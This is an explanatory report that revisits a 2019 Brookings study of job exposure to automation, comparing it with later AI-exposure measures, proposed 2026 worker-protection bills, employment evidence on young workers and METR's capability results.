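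This is the clearest case of a proposal from the report becoming lasting law. The report was not necessarily responsible, since Muro and colleagues were repeating a recommendation from other think tanks. A tuition grant also doesn't cover rent, so it meets only part of the need that the Universal Adjustment Benefit was supposed to cover.

### A few large bets on places

American governments have tended to give small grants to many struggling places, few of which had much chance of recovering. Muro and colleagues proposed holding a competition to choose about ten medium-sized metro areas and giving each extensive support for research, infrastructure and business. These "growth poles" would then help the regions around them grow.

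The proposal does not fit the findings very well. The report found that small towns and rural areas were the most exposed, but the growth poles would be medium-sized cities with good prospects. Smaller places would benefit only if growth spread outwards or their residents could commute or move.

In December 2019 Muro and Whiton developed the idea with Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. *The Case for Growth Centers* recommended spending about $100 billion over ten years on eight to ten metro areas. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $10 billion over five years for at least 20 regional technology hubs, but Congress has provided only a small part of that money. The Commerce Department named 31 hubs in 2023, and in July 2024 it awarded 12 of them about $504 million, an average of $42 million each. It announced another $210 million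 in January 2025, but under the Trump administration it withdrew those awards in May and said it would hold a new competition. The hubs resemble growth poles in design, but at this scale they are closer to the scattered small grants that Muro, Whiton and Atkinson had criticised.

### The bills of 2026

By autumn 2026 several members of Congress had introduced bills to protect workers from AI. Many of the bills would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

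Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a House bill with two colleagues in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, and use the money to create jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Muro and colleagues had wanted public investment in much the same areas.

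In September Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, repaid over time, and would draw on new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Kelly would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks. That would provide much of the income support that the 2019 report called for. Kelly also specified how to fund his proposal, which the report did not do for its own.

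Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon followed in October with the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The US rate has reached that level only in severe recessions, so the extension would do little for someone who lost a job to a machine in a healthy economy.

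Wyden proposed paying such workers "Transition Wages" while they learn new skills. Blake says this support would last up to 26 additional weeks but also, citing Roll Call, up to two years, and doesn't explain the difference.

Transition Wages would be for people displaced by technological change, so officials would again have to decide why each person had lost their job. They would face the same difficulty with Holzer's proposed "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme, which is modelled on TAA. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, which is the principle behind the Universal Adjustment Benefit.

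Even a universal benefit for displaced workers would exclude people who had no job to lose. If employers use AI to avoid hiring beginners, for example, young people who can't find work would not qualify. Wyden's bill includes a separate "jobseeker's allowance" for people whom unemployment insurance does not cover, such as gig workers.

Brookings has since also published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026), which proposes a way to protect workers from disruption by AI and, unlike the 2019 report, estimates what that would cost.

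In late October, all three bills were still proposals. Kelly's had no co-sponsors when introduced, and Wyden's had three, all Democrats, in a Republican-majority Senate. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

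## How later evidence changed the picture, from November 2019 to 2026

The January 2019 ratings combined AI with robots and ordinary software. That November, Muro and colleagues looked at AI on its own in *What jobs are affected by AI?* and found that better-paid, better-educated workers were the most exposed. They used scores calculated by Michael Webb, then a Stanford doctoral student, whose unfinished research they had cited in January.

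### Webb's patent method

Webb looked at what inventors were trying to patent, whereas earlier studies had relied largely on experts' opinions of what machines could do. He started with 16,400 patents whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "neural network". An algorithm extracted 8,000 pairs of verbs and objects from them. For example, it would take "diagnose disease" from the title "Method for diagnosing diseases".

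Webb extracted the same kind of pairs from the Department of Labor's descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. One of a doctor's tasks is to interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition, which gives "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". The more often AI patents mentioned a task's pairs, the higher the task scored. Webb combined the task scores into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that were frequent, important and relevant to the job.

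Finally, he standardised the results:

standardised AI exposure score = (occupation's raw score − average raw score) ÷ standard deviation of the raw scores

An occupation with a score of zero has average overlap with AI patents, and one with a score of +1 has overlap one standard deviation above average.

Companies pay to file patents, so a patent is some evidence that they expect to sell the invention. But it doesn't show that the invention works, and a match between two phrases doesn't show that a machine can do the task. Muro and colleagues therefore treated a high score as a sign that AI would affect an occupation, whether for better or worse.

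They found at least one match in 740 of the 769 occupations, but this is weak evidence of AI's reach because an occupation needed only one matching task to count. They also put 18 percent of employment, or 25 million jobs, in a high-exposure band, 34 percent in a medium band and 48 percent in a low one. They concluded from this that AI would heavily affect only a fairly small segment of jobs.

The way they drew the bands doesn't support that conclusion. According to an endnote, they found where McKinsey's 70 percent line fell in the ranking of occupations and drew the new line at the same point in Webb's ranking, a score of 0.78. About the same proportion of occupations therefore had to count as highly exposed in both reports. The fall from 25 percent of jobs to 18 percent means the occupations at the top of the AI ranking employed fewer people. It doesn't show whether AI would have a smaller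 effect than automation in general.

### The same jobs in two rankings

The order of the occupations is more informative than the size of the bands. The table compares the two reports' averages for some of the main occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Automation potential, January 2019 | AI exposure score, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 |
| Production | 79% | +0.84 |
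| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 |
| Transportation and material moving | 55% | +0.38 |
| Sales | 43% | −0.47 |
| Computer and mathematical | 37% | +1.04 |
| Management | 23% | +0.25 |
| Education | 18% | −0.37 |
| Business and financial operations | 14% | +0.64 |

The two measures differed even more for some individual jobs. Management analysts had an automation potential of only 4 percent but an above-average AI score of +0.73. Restaurant cooks, who belong to the most automatable group in the January ranking, scored −1.37. Market research analysts and marketing specialists scored +3.03, among the highest of the occupations the report lists.

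Both sets of numbers can be right, partly because they cover different technologies. A machine that fries and portions food counts towards a cook's automation potential, but it may not use AI. The scales also differ, because McKinsey estimated the share of a job's tasks that machines could do, while Webb's scores only compare occupations with one another. If AI could do 1 percent of the average job and 2 percent of a management analyst's, the analyst would still score above average.

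Many readers took the two reports to contradict each other. A January 2020 Brookings commentary, *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts*, explained that robots and conventional software mostly replace predictable, routine work, while machine learning finds patterns in data and makes predictions. It argued that the work AI would probably affect matched "almost perfectly" the work automation would probably spare.

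This exaggerates the contrast. Production workers rank high in both reports, while teachers and cleaners rank low. Farming, fishing and forestry has the highest AI score of any group, at +1.48, while legal occupations are only slightly above average at +0.14. The verbs in Webb's patents help explain this. "Control" often appeared with engines, robots and turbines, and "detect" with defects and abnormalities, so a good deal of factory work scored as exposed to AI.

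The geography also changed less than the commentary suggests. Indiana was the most exposed state in both reports, and Dalton, Georgia, only moved from first to second among all metro areas. Greensboro, North Carolina, which the commentary uses as an example of a place highly exposed to automation, also ranked ninth for AI among the 100 largest metro areas. However, San Jose rose from near the bottom of those 100 areas to the top, with a score of +0.20, and Las Vegas, which depends on hotels and restaurants, fell to 98th.

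Men were more exposed than women in both reports. Asian American and white workers were now more exposed than Hispanic and Black workers, reversing January's order. Workers under 25 went from the most exposed age group to the least, since few of them held the analytical and managerial jobs that scored highly.

### Generative AI and office work

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed which kind of AI mattered most for jobs. Most of the systems in the patents Webb analysed recognised, predicted or classified things. Generative AI can also write text and computer code, tasks that make up much of office work.

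In October 2024, Kinder, Briggs, Muro and colleagues estimated in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* that generative AI could disrupt at least half of the tasks of more than 30 percent of workers. The most affected jobs were in middle- and higher-paid professions. The 30 percent is not directly comparable with the 25 percent in the January 2019 report, because it covers one technology instead of many and uses a threshold of 50 percent of tasks instead of 70.

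Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* (early 2025) applied exposure ratings for occupations to the mix of jobs in each county and metro area, much as the January 2019 report had. San Jose, San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington were among the metro areas with high exposure, according to GlobeSt's *Generative AI Impact on Workforce Varies Widely by Region* (2025). Route Fifty's *‘Not your parents’ automation’* (2025) also lists Seattle, Boulder and Salt Lake City.

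The rankings of New York and Washington depend heavily on which technology is measured. In January 2019, Washington had the lowest automation potential of the 100 largest metro areas, and New York State had the lowest of any state. Under Webb's scores, Washington rose to 18th among the large metro areas, but the New York metro area was still only 81st. Both metro areas ranked near the top for exposure to generative AI. According to the Brookings study, generative AI cannot yet do the manual work of factories, construction sites and many in-person services, so exposure is concentrated in cities with many office workers.

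In a commentary, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) concludes that generative AI has upended the assumptions of the January 2019 report. This is fair for well-paid office work, which Brookings had rated as fairly safe. But AEI is wrong to describe Brookings as projecting early computer trends forward. The exposure figures came from McKinsey's judgements of what machines could do, and those judgements went out of date.

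### Who could find another job?

None of these measures shows what would happen to people who lost their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined exposure to AI with an estimate of how easily workers in each occupation could find new work. Muro was again a co-author.

For exposure, they used ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if the model would need additional software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three qualify with the model alone and four only with additional software, its exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5.

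Adaptive capacity, the measure of adaptability, combines workers' savings, their age, the population density of their area, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations, particularly growing ones. The results for the most exposed quarter of the workforce were as follows.

| Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million |
| Between the bottom quarter and the median | 4.5 million |
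| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million |
| All highly exposed workers | 37.1 million |

The total of 37.1 million is close to the 36 million highly exposed jobs of January 2019 only by coincidence. The earlier figure counted jobs in which more than a fixed share of tasks could be automated. The new figure counts the most exposed quarter of the workforce, so it would stay at about a quarter however capable AI became.

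Software developers, lawyers and financial managers are highly exposed but relatively adaptable. They tend to have savings and to live in cities with many employers. Most of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers have clerical or administrative jobs, including 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants. About 86 percent of the vulnerable workers are women.

Clerical work thus became a central concern again. January's report had rated much of it as automatable, but Webb's scores later put its exposure to AI below average. For clerical work, the older, broader measure was the better guide to generative AI.

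The places with the largest shares of vulnerable workers are mostly small, including college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada. The January 2019 report had described small places as highly exposed, except for university towns and state capitals. These university towns and capitals have less factory work than other towns of their size but plenty of administrative work.

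The number of vulnerable workers is uncertain. Manning and Aguirre (2026) put it at 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, the book-chapter version of the underlying research. The index also relies mainly on evidence from local layoffs, in which workers who lost a job could look for similar ones elsewhere. Transferable skills would help a software developer less if AI reduced demand in many related occupations at once, and Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index would then be less useful.

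### McKinsey raises its estimate

McKinsey has also revised the estimates that the January 2019 report depended on. McKinsey's 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, raised the estimated share of working time that machines could technically take over from about half to between 60 and 70 percent, largely because of generative AI.

In November 2025 Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours. They divided the hours by whether the work requires physical abilities:

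| Type of work | Share of US work hours | Automatable | Not automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physical | 65% | 44% | 21% |
| Physical | 35% | 13% | 22% |
| All work | 100% | 57% | 43% |

Yee and colleagues assign 44 of the 57 percentage points to "agents" and 13 to "robots". They define agents as any machines that do non-physical work, including software without AI, so the 44 points don't measure AI alone. The 57 percent comes from the more cautious of two scenarios, and the other gives 65 percent. So although 57 percent is below McKinsey's 2023 range of 60 to 70 percent, this doesn't necessarily mean that McKinsey's estimate has fallen. The 2023 range was not specific to the United States, and it matches Yee and colleagues' worldwide estimate in their less cautious scenario.

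The 57 percent is roughly comparable with the 46 percent average in the January 2019 report, because McKinsey used much the same method for both. But Brookings weighted McKinsey's ratings by 2016 jobs, while the new figure uses 2024 work hours. The 11-point rise is therefore a reasonable sign that machines can do more, but not an exact measure of technical progress. It also can't be used to update the headline figure of 25 percent, which is the share of jobs rated above 70 percent.

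The change in individual occupations is probably more important. Yee and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the workforce is in occupations where agents could do most of the work, such as accounting, law and software development. These occupations pay $70,000 on average. Another 8 percent work in occupations where robots could do most of the work, such as cooking and welding, which pay $42,000 on average. McKinsey still considers kitchen work highly automatable, but it no longer considers a professional salary a sign that a job is safe from automation.

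### What has happened to employment

Job counts are a poor way to test a measure of technical potential for automation, because an occupation can grow even if machines could do most of its tasks, and it can shrink for unrelated reasons. Restaurants, for example, cut millions of jobs in 2020 because of the pandemic. Comparisons over long periods are also harder because the government revised its list of occupations in 2018 and merged some of the relevant ones, such as fast-food workers and counter attendants.

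In November 2019, Muro and colleagues named radiologists among the well-paid workers whom AI would affect, though they noted that reading images accounted for just two of the occupation's 29 tasks. The number of radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, according to Yee and colleagues, even as hospitals adopted AI. This growth counts against reading the exposure score as a forecast of job losses, but it doesn't refute the score itself, which never predicted fewer radiologists.

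Employment data can show whether exposed occupations have begun to do worse than others, and for whom. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of US workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

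The 19 percent figure is a gap between two groups, so employment in the exposed group may not have fallen by that much. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assisted workers.

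Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Neither of the 2019 reports could have shown this difference by experience, because both gave everyone in an occupation the same rating.

The finding holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and control for rising interest rates. It weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The divergence is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem right to describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI was the cause.

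Two studies from September 2026 reported different results for recent graduates. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

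The two findings are partly compatible. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. The Census Bureau result also concerns the most exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates and so could hide a problem limited to a few fields.

The evidence on pay is harder to reconcile. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations with the most AI use, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite for young workers, whose employment adjusted while their base pay did not. Edlich and Slok may have missed a fall in the hiring of beginners because they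 looked at whole occupations, but this doesn't explain the disagreement about wages.

They also found the largest wage effects among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and none among top earners. If that is correct, professionals' high exposure does not mean they will bear most of the cost.

### Software developers and the 8 percent rating

Tests of what AI can do are a better check on the ratings than job counts are. Software developers are the clearest case, because McKinsey rated their automation potential at only 8 percent in 2017.

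METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR originally found that the time horizons of the leading models doubled about every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially and that the gains continued on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as coding.

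In 2025 Yee and colleagues counted software developers among the workers whose jobs agents could mostly do, and AI has improved since, so the 8 percent rating is far too low for late 2026. The rating may have fairly described the technology of 2017, when no system could write a substantial program from a description in ordinary English. But the January 2019 report used it to suggest which jobs would be safe in the coming decades, and for software developers that suggestion proved wrong in less than ten years.

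A time horizon can't be converted into a new percentage, because developers do more than write code. In METR's tests, models were weaker on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Deciding what software to build, and whether it meets its users' needs, is probably more like these tasks than like coding, so developers may keep that part of the job for longer.
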